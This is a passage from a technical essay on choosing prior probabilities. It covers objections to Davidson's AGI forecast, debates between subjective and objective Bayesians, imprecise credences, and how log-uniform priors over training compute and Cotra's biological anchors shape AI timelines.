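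Davidson conceded that the simple model wrongly makes the first year the most likely one. He replied that the forecast depends on the distribution that the trials imply for the total time or effort required, so the trials need not be taken literally. He also tried a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own urn, while keeping the probability of AGI in the first century at about 25 per cent. The yearly chance of AGI then started very low and overtook that of the simple model after 25 to 50 years. This moved probability from the early decades to the later ones, which raised the forecast for 2036 from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements, and to 6.9 per cent with a hundred. So the objection is right about the 1950s but does not by itself lower the forecast for 2036. It could do so for someone who thought that several achievements were still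 missing in 2020, but Davidson's imaginary recluse did not know enough to judge that.

The starting date is also open to dispute. People tried to save themselves work long before 1956, and if the trials began in 5000 BC, some 7,000 failures would reduce the forecast to about 0.2 per cent. Davidson answered that a year in ancient times brought much less technological progress than a modern one. When he weighted the years by his estimate of that progress, all the years before 1956 counted as about 139 modern years, and the forecast was 3.1 per cent.

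A harder objection is that a prior may rely on hindsight. When Open Philanthropy announced the report on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a commenter defended Laplace's rule. The commenter wrote that the participants at Dartmouth had been "gloriously optimistic", so a high first-trial probability might match what people thought in 1956. The commenter also suspected Davidson of using the same evidence twice. Davidson had lowered the first-trial probability because AGI is a highly ambitious goal, but perhaps we know how ambitious it is only because researchers failed to reach it for 65 years. If so, those failures had already lowered his prior before he updated on them.

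Davidson doubted that even the Dartmouth participants would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance within a year, and thought they would have been wrong to. He did accept their optimism as some reason for a higher figure. He also thought "highly ambitious" would have been a fair description of AGI in 1956, since it would allow nearly all labour to be automated. But he conceded that knowing about the later failures might have influenced his range, which would make it too low. Savage had said that people who have learned the facts can no longer easily tell what they would have bet beforehand. The 1956 prior was Davidson's opinion in 2021 about what would have been reasonable 65 years earlier, and no record from 1956 can show how much hindsight affected it. A reader who suspects that hindsight lowered it considerably can raise the first-trial probability to 1/50, the top of the range Davidson thought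 defensible. With calendar years as trials, the forecast for 2036 is then 12 per cent.

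## Objections from objective Bayesians and defenders of imprecise belief

Davidson thought that another person could reasonably start from a first-trial probability three times higher or lower than his own 1/300. An objective Bayesian would say that if the two have the same information, at least one of them has made a mistake, even if both are coherent.

### Same information, same prior

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, made it a basic requirement that people with the same prior information assign the same prior probabilities, and he thought it "psychologically impossible to quarrel with" this. Savage disagreed and allowed many priors for the same state of knowledge. Jaynes concluded that personal probability "belongs to the field of psychology and has no place in applied statistics". He did not want to exclude expert judgement, and he thought an engineer's opinion of a machine, based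 on calculations of stress and wear, was as good as the results of a random experiment. But he wanted the analysis to use the calculations and leave out the opinion.

The requirement is of little use without a method for turning information into a prior, and Jaynes relied mainly on his maximum-entropy rule. In his example, an impurity atom sits at one of many sites along a crystal, and a wave, cos(kx), varies between 1 and −1 along the sites. Earlier X-ray experiments found that the wave averaged 0.3 at the impurity's site. The maximum-entropy distribution then makes the probability of each site proportional to e^(0.63 cos(kx)), so a site at a crest is about 3.5 times as probable as one in a trough. Any two physicists who know this average and accept the rule will agree on that figure. For continuous quantities, Jaynes added symmetry arguments like the one about minutes and seconds.

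Jaynes applied the method only to what he called testable information, meaning information that any proposed prior either clearly fits or clearly doesn't. An average of 0.3 is testable in this sense. He agreed that the news that "Jones was very pleased" at the suggestion that a quantity might exceed 100 would be relevant if Jones was wise, but it isn't testable. Much of what Davidson knew in 2021, such as how ambitious a goal AGI seemed, is more like the news about Jones.

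The physicist Giulio D'Agostini answered Jaynes on behalf of the subjectivists in *Role and Meaning of Subjective Probability* (2000). He points out that no two people have identical brains, so no two have identical knowledge, and Jaynes's requirement hardly ever applies. Jaynes wanted to begin from complete ignorance, and D'Agostini asks whether that means at conception or at birth. He also denies that "subjective" means "arbitrary". Like de Finetti, he insists that a person has to use everything relevant that she knows, which for him includes symmetries, past frequencies and the fact that other people would offer different odds.

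Subjectivists expect people to agree when they share the information that matters. D'Agostini imagines six identical-looking boxes of five balls, containing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 white balls. Somebody picks a box at random, draws a white ball from it and puts the ball back. Almost everyone would give the first draw a probability of 1/2 of being white, and the second a probability of

(0² + 1² + 2² + 3² + 4² + 5²) / (6 × 5²) ÷ 1/2 ≈ 0.73

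No box has 73 per cent white balls, so the figure describes what people know about the box rather than the box itself. D'Agostini calls such probabilities intersubjective.

D'Agostini's remark about brains is true, but it does not fully answer Jaynes. If different knowledge explained every disagreement, people could pool what they knew and arrive at one prior. Subjectivists think that two forecasters could study the same files for a year and still differ over how closely AGI resembles earlier technologies. D'Agostini gives no reason to rule out that one of them is mistaken, but Jaynes has no method for finding out which one, because the files contain little testable information. Objective Bayesians can fairly call a prior arbitrary if the forecaster ignored a symmetry or a record of frequencies. If she used everything she knew, their charge rests on the hope that someone will find a better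 rule for choosing priors.

Formal rules have also led people with apparently the same information to different answers. Suppose an engineer times two random waits, the first lasting 10 minutes and the second 1 minute. She thinks it equally likely that the second process runs at the same rate as the first or ten times as fast. A statistician who sees both times and puts a flat prior on the first rate, over all positive numbers, calculates odds of

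10 × (11/20)³ ≈ 1.66

in favour of the faster rate. Her colleague hears only that the second wait was a tenth as long as the first. The probability of that ratio doesn't depend on the first rate, so he needs no prior for it, and he gets odds of

10 × (11/20)² ≈ 3.03

The statistician would have reached the same 1.66 for waits of 100 minutes and 10 minutes, so she seems to have used only the ratio, which her colleague also knew. Statisticians call such a conflict a marginalization paradox. It can arise only with an improper prior, such as this flat one, and many "noninformative" priors are improper. A log-uniform prior on the rate would have given 3.03 both times, which supports Jaynes's symmetry argument in this case. But these paradoxes helped change Lindley's mind. In a passage that *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part V)* quotes, he recalls that he "clung to the improper priors and the attempt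 to be objective" until the paradoxes damaged them.

In 1951 de Finetti proposed a "multisubjective" theory of decisions. It would look for actions that people with different priors could all accept, a more modest aim than a shared prior. Suppose three engineers put the probability of a hidden crack in a bridge at 2, 5 and 20 per cent. An inspection costs $10,000 and would certainly find a crack in time for a cheap repair, while an undetected crack would cost $1 million. Without an inspection, the three expect to lose $20,000, $50,000 and $200,000, so they all want one. A fourth engineer who put the probability at 0.5 per cent would not want one, and de Finetti's theory would not prove him wrong.

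### Equal evidence and equal confidence

Savage's complaint that nobody can define "knowing nothing" has less force against the philosopher Roger White, who in 2010 defended the principle of indifference as a rule about confidence. If a person's evidence supports two propositions equally, she should be equally confident of both. Someone with no information about a bent coin should then be as confident of heads as of tails. On this reading, the principle does not derive facts about the world from ignorance, so she does not have to claim that the coin is fair or that it would land heads half the time.

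White also thought that critics had misdiagnosed the paradoxes. Take the man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Someone with no evidence may judge that "France" and "Ireland" have equal support, and also that "France" and "Ireland or Great Britain" have equal support. It follows that "Ireland" has exactly as much support as "Ireland or Great Britain". White would call this absurd, because the longer proposition is true whenever the shorter one is, and in other cases too. The absurdity appears before anyone has mentioned credences, so he blamed a mistaken judgement of support and not the principle of indifference. (Norton accepts the conclusion that White rejects.)

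In *Impermissive Bayesianism*, Christopher Meacham argues that White's defence fails. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't show which of a person's judgements of support is mistaken. For the mixture of water and wine, the evidence seems to favour neither ratio, and White's principle gives no probability until somebody decides which intervals have equal support. A subjectivist can accept that a person who judges the support equal should have equal credences, and add that the judgement is her own. White would answer that the judgement can be correct or incorrect whatever the person thinks. This is close to Keynes's view, and Ramsey's reply that people agree very little about relations of support also applies to it.

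### Indifference as caution

The philosopher Jon Williamson defends indifference by its consequences. Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the Principle of Indifference*, considers three versions of the principle:

- A person with no evidence should give every basic possibility the same credence.
- She should also do so if her evidence treats the possibilities symmetrically.
- She should do so whenever her evidence permits it.

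The last version is the strongest. If someone knows only that the chance of an event lies between 0.4 and 0.9, this version requires a credence of 0.5, even though most of that range is above 0.5.

Williamson supposes that she doesn't know what decisions she will face, and asks what loss she should expect from her credences. He assumes that fully believing a truth costs nothing, that the loss grows as her credence in the truth falls, that the loss on a proposition depends only on her credence in it, and that losses on independent matters add up. Together these assumptions make the loss proportional to −ln b, where b is her credence in what turned out to be true. If the chance of the event is p and her credence is b, her expected loss is

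−p ln b − (1 − p) ln(1 − b)

| Credence | Expected loss if the chance is 0.4 | Expected loss if the chance is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.36 |

With a credence of 0.5, she expects to lose 0.69 whatever the chance is. Any other credence gives her a higher expected loss for some chances in the range, so 0.5 minimizes her worst-case expected loss.

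This is a good argument for a very cautious person. Somebody who suspects that the chance is close to 0.9 expects to do better with a credence of 0.8, and she needs a reason to care only about the worst case. Williamson says that the principle "goes well beyond the evidence", so he prefers to justify it by its practical results. A subjectivist can agree with him and treat indifference as a policy that only some people will want.

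The argument is also limited to finite lists of possibilities, because Williamson regards applying the principle to infinite domains as very controversial. It therefore doesn't settle whether a forecaster should spread belief evenly over compute or over its logarithm. Even on a finite list, the basic possibilities are the finest ones that a person can express, so her credence in "France" should fall if she learns to divide "the British Isles" into two.

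### From known chances to equal credences

Many subjectivists accept one rule besides coherence, which the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle. Under this rule, a person who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance, unless she has other evidence that overrides it. For example, if she knows that yesterday's chance of rain today was 0.8, her credence should be 0.8, unless she can already see that it is raining.

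Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues (2015), in *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference*, argue that nobody can accept this rule and still reject indifference. They imagine two tests, which can each be positive or negative. A person knows that the chance of a positive result on test A is 0.8. She knows nothing about test F, or about any connection between the tests. The argument then runs as follows:

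1. By the Principal Principle, her credence in a positive A should be 0.8.
2. If she learned that F was positive, her credence in a positive A should still be 0.8, because she has no evidence that connects the tests.
3. If she learned only that the two tests had the same result, her credence in a positive A should again still be 0.8, because she has no evidence about what F's result was.
4. She can satisfy all of these conditions only if her credence in a positive F is 0.5.

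To see why the last step follows, let f be her credence in a positive F. Her credence that both tests are positive is 0.8f, and her credence that both are negative is 0.2(1 − f). After she learns that the results match, her credence in a positive A is

0.8f / (0.8f + 0.2(1 − f))

| f | Credence in a positive A after learning that the results match |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
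| 0.9 | 0.97 |

Only f = 0.5 leaves the 0.8 unchanged. Hawthorne and colleagues restrict the argument to logically simple propositions that carry no information about their own probability, which excludes "ticket 97 won a fair lottery with a thousand tickets". They conclude that a Bayesian should accept both principles or neither, and that the popular position of accepting only one is unstable. They think similar reasoning applies to anyone who defers to an expert's credences or to her own future credences.

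Step 3 is the weak point. A subjectivist who gives a positive F a credence of 0.1 thinks that if the results match, both are probably negative, so she will take news of a match as evidence against a positive A. Hawthorne and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that her 0.1 rests on no evidence, and that an arbitrary preference should not override a known chance. But a subjectivist does not accept that an opinion must give way because no evidence compels it, so the reply assumes much of what Hawthorne and colleagues set out to prove.

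Richard Pettigrew made the objection more precise in *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*. Lewis had never defined what counts as overriding a chance. On the definition Pettigrew adopts, information overrides a known chance unless it is independent of the event according to every chance distribution that might be the true one. The information that two results match is not independent in this way. Pettigrew proves that, even when F is irrelevant to A, the chance of A given a match can be anything from 0 to 1.

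The definition implies that rain in Addis Ababa might override the chance that a coin in Quito lands heads, which at first seems too strict. Pettigrew replies that a person with no evidence cannot rule out a connection between the rain and the coin. She might think that positive and negative connections are equally likely and cancel out, but then she would be assuming the principle of indifference.

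He also describes someone who respects chances but rejects the principle of indifference. Suppose she has no evidence about the chance that a sample of uranium will decay within the hour, which could be anything from 0 to 1. She can give more weight to the low chances, so that their weighted average, and therefore her credence, is 0.2. If she learned the true chance, she would adopt it as her credence. She violates neither coherence nor the version of the Principal Principle that Pettigrew defends.

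Gyenis and Wronski (2017), in *Is it the Principal Principle that implies the Principle of Indifference?*, show that the result about f can be obtained without anything resembling the Principal Principle, which suggests that the result comes from the other assumptions. Gallow, in *The Principle of Indifference and the Principal Principle are Incompatible*, argues that nobody can consistently hold both principles.

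Pettigrew's uranium example shows that the middle position is coherent. De Finetti was not the target, because he regarded unknown chances as a convenient fiction.

### Writing down a prior one believes

Unlike the critics so far, the statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that a person has a prior to criticise. In *U-PHIL*, a comment on an essay by Stephen Senn, he agrees with Senn that de Finetti's approach is impossible to carry out. He asks why someone who could construct a prior she really believed wouldn't just look at the data and write down her posterior. He finds it absurd to think that people can just write down a distribution that represents their uncertainty, given how hard any serious problem of inference is.

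His question has a good answer for small problems. The physicist who was 99 per cent sure of a model should be about 20 per cent sure after two experiments that record nothing, and hardly anyone could guess that figure. People can have clear opinions about how probable a model was at the start and how probable the evidence would be if it were true or false, yet combine them badly, so they use Bayes's theorem to do it. If they find some later probability easier to judge, they can start with that and work backwards to the prior, as de Finetti recommended.

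This answer does not extend easily to models with thousands of unknowns. Ritov gives an example in which an honest prior misleads a statistician. In a version with figures, a health service wants to know what share of 10,000 patients carry an infection, but tests only some of them. Half of the patients each have a 0.1 chance of being tested, and the other half each have a 0.9 chance. The statistician knows these chances but sees no reason to link them to infection, so she treats the two as unrelated in her prior. In fact, 60 per cent of the first half carry the infection, compared with 40 per cent of the second.

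The service tests about 500 patients from the first half, of whom 300 are positive, and 4,500 from the second half, of whom 1,800 are positive. On the statistician's prior, a patient's chance of a test is irrelevant, so her estimate is close to the raw share:

(300 + 1,800) / 5,000 = 0.42

A statistician who doesn't use priors could instead divide each group's positives by its chance of a test, which allows for the patients whom the service missed:

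(300/0.1 + 1,800/0.9) / 10,000 = 0.50

The second estimate is right. If the service tested more patients in the same proportions, the first statistician would only become more confident in 42 per cent.

A subjectivist will reply that she should have given some probability to a connection between testing and infection, since de Finetti warned against discarding improbable hypotheses. She would then have noticed the difference between 60 and 40 per cent. This reply is right when there are only two groups. In Ritov's version, every patient can have a different chance of a test, and the connection could take more forms than anyone has opinions about. Bayesians can construct a prior that reproduces the better estimate, but they choose that prior because the estimate is good, not because they believe the prior.

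Ritov finds the same pattern in other large problems. The priors that work well often change with the quantity the statistician wants to estimate, although de Finetti required a single prior for all inferences from the same hypotheses. Some also change with sample size, but a person's belief before she sees any data can't sensibly depend on whether she is about to receive a thousand observations or a million.

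This objection seems correct about large models, and it means that many published Bayesian analyses don't report anybody's beliefs. It doesn't show that such priors express ignorance, so it doesn't affect the subjectivists' main claim. It is also less serious for a forecast about one quantity, since a person can compare a few intervals and check whether her answers are consistent, though she may still be unable to choose between 0.3 and 0.7.

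### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg argued that a reasonable person need not have a single probability for everything. In one of his examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Would you rather win $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red, or if it is black? And would you rather win $100 if it is red or yellow, or if it is black or yellow?

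Many people choose red in the first case and black or yellow in the second, because they like to know how many balls would win. If they had probabilities r, b and y for red, black and yellow, the first choice would imply r > b. The second would imply b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r. No probabilities fit both choices. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the second case differs from the first only in adding the same prize for yellow to both options.

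Howard Raiffa, a Harvard statistician who sided with Savage, found that people who made these choices often changed them when he set out the problem differently. He concluded that they needed teaching. Ellsberg replied that many thoughtful people stood by their choices after reflection, and he reported that Savage had been one of them in February 1958. Savage had earlier made a similar lapse over Allais's gambles, which he called an error and corrected. He never disputed Ellsberg's report in public or in his surviving letters.

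William Fellner, an economist at Yale, made a related point in the same year. He thought people give less weight to probabilities they regard as shaky, and that it was arbitrary to forbid this. Savage told Fellner in 1963 that he found his own assumptions unsatisfactory in some ways, but did not know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones. He said he would welcome a better system. In print he was firmer, calling vagueness "a truth, sometimes unpleasant but not to be escaped by a new theory".

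### A range of prices

The London statistician Cedric Smith had already gone some way towards such a system. De Finetti's bettor names one price at which she will either buy or sell a bet, but Smith let her name separate buying and selling prices. Suppose she will pay up to $30 for a bet that pays $100 if some event happens, and will sell the same bet for $70 or more. Between those prices she will do neither. Her credence is then imprecise, ranging from 0.3 to 0.7.

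She is still safe from a Dutch book. Somebody with a precise credence of 0.5 would buy at $30 and sell at $70, so he would approve of every bet she accepts. No package of bets he approves of can lose in every case, so none of hers can either. The betting argument shows that a person's prices must be compatible with at least one probability distribution. De Finetti derived a single distribution from it only because he required the bettor to buy and sell at the same price.

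Later writers represent such a person by a set of distributions, each of which she updates by Bayes's theorem. In Ellsberg's urn, every distribution in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, while the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. If she judges each bet by its lowest expected value, red is worth $33 and black is worth nothing, while "red or yellow" is worth $33 and "black or yellow" is worth $67. She therefore makes the choices that Savage's axioms forbid. Starting in the 1980s, economists worked out axioms for such rules, roughly what Savage had asked Fellner for.

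A set of distributions can also describe the ignorance that Norton says no single distribution can represent. Someone can give "Ireland", "Great Britain" and "Ireland or Great Britain" the same range, from 0 to 1. Each distribution in her set obeys the addition rule, and the set as a whole favours none of the three. This improves on a flat prior, which gives each a definite number.

De Finetti and Savage discussed Smith's proposal in a joint 1962 paper, written in Italian. In it, Savage admitted that his probability for a total war in the near future was very uncertain. They compared a vague person to a group whose members disagree, and accepted that Smith had given a precise criterion for the ends of that person's range. But in a letter to de Finetti that year, Savage worried that upper and lower probabilities "at least double the vagueness that they intended to alleviate". Someone who can't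 say whether her credence is 0.5 or 0.6 may find it no easier to say whether her range begins at 0.3 or 0.35.

### What imprecision costs

Evidence can widen a range of credences, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose Ann is about to toss a fair coin, so her credence in heads is exactly 0.5. Her credence that a certain company will fail this year ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. Before she sees how the coin landed, a friend who knows whether the company will fail looks at it and truthfully tells her either "it landed heads if and only if the company will fail" or "it landed heads if and only if the company will survive".

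If she hears the first message, heads and failure are now true or false together, so they must have the same credence. For a distribution that gives failure a probability f, the new probability of heads is

0.5f / (0.5f + 0.5(1 − f)) = f

Her credence in heads therefore widens from 0.5 to the range 0.3–0.7. The second message would make her credence 1 − f, which has the same range. She knows before the friend speaks that either message will make her credence in heads less precise, even though the coin is fair.

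This can change which bets she accepts. At the start, she would pay $45 for a bet that pays $100 on heads, because she expects to gain $5. After either message, the bet's lowest expected value is $30, so she will refuse to pay $45 if she judges bets by their lowest expected value. She might then pay the friend to keep quiet. A person with a precise credence of 0.6 in the company's failure would move to a credence of 0.6 or 0.4 in heads, depending on the message, and would have no reason to avoid hearing it.

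Defenders of imprecise credences can say that dilation is correct. Once Ann knows that heads and failure go together, her ignorance about the company extends to the coin. That is plausible as a description of her evidence, but she is still worse off if she acts on the lowest value. Hawthorne and colleagues base their argument on the same calculation. They would insist that her credence in heads should stay at the known chance of 0.5 after the message, which is possible only if her credence in the company's failure was 0.5 all along.

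A range can also leave a person unable to decide. The philosopher Adam Elga described two bets on the same event, which somebody offers one straight after the other:

| | The event happens | It does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 for certain. A person with a precise credence p expects 15 − 25p dollars from bet A and 25p − 10 from bet B. Bet A has a positive expected value if p is below 0.6, and bet B does if p is above 0.4, so she always wants at least one of them. For someone with an imprecise credence of 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value of each bet runs from −$2.50 to $7.50. Her credences don't require her to accept either bet, and if she refuses both she gives up a certain $5.

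She could avoid this by planning for both bets together, or by remembering that she refused the first. But then whether she should take bet B depends on an offer that is no longer open, as well as on what B can win or lose. Picking one number from her range whenever she has to act would also work, although Savage might have asked how her behaviour then differed from that of someone with a precise but shaky opinion.

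Neither problem proves that a person with vague beliefs should pretend to be precise, but both make it harder to regard a range as purely an improvement on a single prior. A government that has to choose a budget will still need some rule for getting from the range to a decision. Subjectivists can adopt ranges and still object to flat priors, since a person who gives 10^31 operations a probability between 0.1 and 0.8 has not said 0.5. But they would have to give up the claim that every rational person acts on one distribution. Savage himself had doubts about that claim. In an April 1964 letter to de Finetti, he called the thesis of their joint paper, that anyone who does not act on some prior exposes herself to unnecessary loss, "somewhat exaggerated".

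## What a log-uniform prior over training compute claims

A forecaster who does settle on a single log-uniform distribution over training compute takes on definite beliefs. If C, the compute that some capability requires, again ranges from 10^26 to 10^36 operations, she believes C is exactly as likely to fall between 10^26 and 10^27 as between 10^35 and 10^36, although the second interval is a billion times as wide. She needs reasons to think the difference in width doesn't matter, and she may have good ones.

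### Equal chances for every factor of ten

Her prior also determines how she updates after a failure. If a training run of 10^31 operations does not produce the capability, five orders of magnitude remain in her range, and she has to divide her belief equally among them.

| Largest run that has failed | Probability that ten times as much would be enough |
|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1/10 |
| 10^31 | 1/5 |
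| 10^34 | 1/2 |
| 10^35 | 1 |

She becomes more hopeful about the next step with every failure, whereas in Davidson's urn each black ball makes the next draw less likely to be white. Many people would become less hopeful too, because after nine failed steps they would suspect that the developers lacked something other than compute. Someone who thinks this way can set aside some probability for the claim that no amount of compute would be enough. If she sets aside 0.1, each order of magnitude gets 0.09, and after a failure at 10^35 she gives the last step 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47.

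To get dates from her prior, she needs a growth rate. If the largest training run grows by r orders of magnitude a year, each year inside the range adds r/10 to the probability that developers have reached C. The 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives figures from Epoch AI, based on data from 2020 to 2025 and on companies' plans, in which training compute grows 3.6-fold a year. Then

r = log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 0.56

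and each year adds about 5.6 percentage points. She reaches even odds after nine years and certainty after eighteen. Steady exponential growth turns a prior that is flat on log C into one that is flat on the calendar, so she thinks the capability is as likely to arrive in the first year as in the seventeenth. For someone flat on C itself, the final year alone would have a probability of 1 − 1/3.6, or 72 per cent.

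Better methods also reduce the compute that a given capability needs. Forecasters allow for this by using effective compute, which grows 10.7-fold a year in the same figures, so r is about 1.03. Each year then adds 10.3 percentage points, and developers cross the whole range in under ten years.

She can use the faster rate only if C means the compute required with the methods of some fixed year, such as 2026. She would use 3.6 if C were a number of physical operations that better methods could not reduce, but hardly anyone believes such a number exists.

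Growth may have changed since those figures came out. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), Epoch AI's Josh You finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. This spending also covers experiments and serving customers, so it doesn't directly show how fast the largest training run is growing.

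### The ends of the range

The forecaster chose the two ends of the range before she spread her probability evenly across it on a log scale. Raising the top from 10^36 to 10^46 halves her probability that 10^31 operations would be enough, even though it looks like a modest admission that she knows less about C.

| Range for C | P(C ≤ 10^31) | Added by each year inside the range, at 3.6-fold growth |
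|---|---|---|
| 10^26 to 10^36 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 5.6 points |
| 10^26 to 10^41 | 5/15 ≈ 0.33 | 3.7 points |
| 10^26 to 10^46 | 5/20 = 0.25 | 2.8 points |
| 10^28 to 10^36 | 3/8 ≈ 0.38 | 7.0 points |

She can't avoid choosing an upper limit by removing it, because her prior would then be improper. If she hedges between two limits, her prior is no longer flat. Suppose she thinks 10^36 and 10^46 are equally good candidates. She should then average the two priors, which gives 0.075 to each of the first ten orders of magnitude and 0.025 to each of the next ten. Her probability for values up to 10^31 is then 0.375. A flat prior with sharp edges means she is certain where the range ends, and if she is unsure, her prior will usually tail off.

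### Reasons for counting in factors of ten

One reason forecasters chose the logarithm is scaling laws, the regular relations researchers have found between a model's training compute and its performance. In a visual guide to Cotra's report on biological anchors, Epoch AI cites these regular returns as a reason to base forecasts on compute. It adds that many successful methods were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had more compute, and that compute is easier to measure than "data" or "algorithms".

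Suppose each tenfold increase in compute reduces a model's loss, its error in predicting text, by 11 per cent. Equal factors of compute then bring equal proportional reductions in loss. If the forecaster also thinks that the capability is equally likely to appear at each of those reductions, she should be flat on log C. But she might think it equally likely to appear at each equal absolute reduction. She would then be flat on the loss itself, and

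P(C ≤ 10^31) = (1 − 0.89^5) / (1 − 0.89^10) ≈ 0.64

The compute needed would now be nearly three times as likely to fall between 10^26 and 10^27 as between 10^35 and 10^36. The scaling law, which is the same in both cases, relates compute to loss, but she still has to decide how loss relates to the capability.

No one has a good way to settle whether each factor of ten in training compute brings the same improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale, on which one unit would always represent the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. Benchmark scores and similar measures are related to capability, but a one-point gain may represent more improvement at some scores than at others. If he is right, "each factor of ten brings the same improvement" is true only relative to some chosen measure,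 and choosing the measure is the old problem of choosing a scale.

Multiplication gives a different reason for using the logarithm. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates training compute as a product:

C = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. P is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. K and α describe how the amount of data needed grows with the number of parameters. If someone knows each factor only to within some multiple, the uncertainties add on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

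This is a good argument for using a log scale, but it usually favours a bell-shaped prior over a flat one. Independent uncertainties tend to cancel, since the product is very low only when all the factors are low together. The table splits the same ten orders of magnitude among one, two or five independent factors, each with a log-uniform prior.

| Source of the uncertainty | 10^26 to 10^27 | 10^30 to 10^31 |
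|---|---|---|
| One factor spanning ten orders | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two factors spanning five orders each | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Five factors spanning two orders each | 0.0003 | 0.28 |

All three priors assign a probability of 0.5 to 10^31 operations being enough, so the forecasters would agree on the question this example began with. But their probabilities that 10^27 is enough would differ by a factor of more than 300, and a government worried about the next two years would care more about that difference.

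Two features of Cotra's calculation weaken the argument for a bell shape. First, her factors aren't independent. She gave P the same distribution as F, shifted down by 1.5 orders of magnitude, and on her default assumptions α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times the F also has ten times the P and needs about 63 times the compute. Second, one factor can dominate the others. The horizon length, H, was her largest source of uncertainty, and she found any value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. If a forecaster has a flat prior on the logarithm of H over nine orders of magnitude and is fairly sure of everything else, the resulting prior for C will also be nearly flat, with rounded ends. The forecaster would then have to explain why the prior on H is flat.

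A third argument comes from estimates based on the brain. According to Epoch AI's guide, the medians of Cotra's six biological comparisons run from about 10^28 to about 10^41 operations. A prior flat on C up to 10^41 gives a probability of only one in ten thousand that C is at most 10^37, although five of the six medians are at or below 10^37. Anyone who takes the lower estimates at all seriously must reject that prior. But an analyst who trusts the estimates should do as Cotra did and put more probability near them than between them, and more near the ones she finds convincing.

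### Cotra's weighted anchors

Cotra wanted to know when developers could afford to train a transformative model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from the human brain, the one proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it took to "train" the brain. She called the possible answers anchors and gave each a probability.

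| Anchor | Basis | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A brain-like model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network with feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
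| Long horizon | A brain-like network with feedback over months or years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor allows | — | 10% |

She doubted the lifetime anchor because AI models need many more examples than people to learn a task. She gave the short horizon substantial weight partly because several researchers thought that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute. She thought the medium horizon was most likely because a model that learns over hours or days should be able to do more important work than one that learns over seconds, and developers might find ways to avoid training on tasks that last for months.

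Cotra set the weights for the long-horizon and evolution anchors by subtraction. She first judged it about 80 per cent likely that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute would work, and about 90 per cent likely that the evolution anchor or one requiring less compute would. Subtracting the other anchors' weights left 15 per cent for the long horizon and 10 per cent for evolution. De Finetti would have approved of starting with whichever probabilities one finds easiest to judge. Cotra thought others could reasonably put the 80 per cent nearer a third, and the 10 per cent for "none of these" at 25, but she did not see how anyone could defend putting the latter at 50. She called the division among the anchors "dependent on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

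Cotra also adjusted her probabilities for evidence. The game-playing system AlphaStar had used about 10^23 operations, and she reasoned that if a little more were enough for a transformative model, some company would already have built one. She removed all the probability below 10^23 and reduced it between 10^23 and 10^27, by less at higher levels of compute. This is the update on failure described earlier, but with a gradual cutoff instead of a sharp one. It removed about 30 per cent of the probability from the lifetime anchor, about 10 per cent from the short horizon, and less than 5 per cent from each of the others.

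The resulting distribution has a logarithmic scale but is not log-uniform. Anchors with 60 per cent of the weight have medians within three orders of magnitude, between 10^32 and 10^35. The overall median is roughly 10^35. Cotra combined this distribution with forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to get a median date of 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and a probability of about 8 per cent by 2030.

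Six years later those dates look much too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* blames algorithmic progress above all. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She thought progress towards a transformative model would be slower, because researchers could not work on that goal directly, so she assumed a halving every two to three years. Epoch AI's figures imply a halving about every eight months. In total, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. (Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold, so the same number appears twice by coincidence.)

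Crossing the twelve orders of magnitude from 10^23 to 10^35 takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. Cotra's median was even later because she expected growth to slow after 2025. She could therefore have made the error even with a good prior over C. According to the essay, dropping every anchor except the medium horizon would have left the forecast almost unchanged, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. The essay also says it is too early to know whether the anchors were well chosen or Cotra was lucky, which seems right, since nobody had built a transformative model when it was published.

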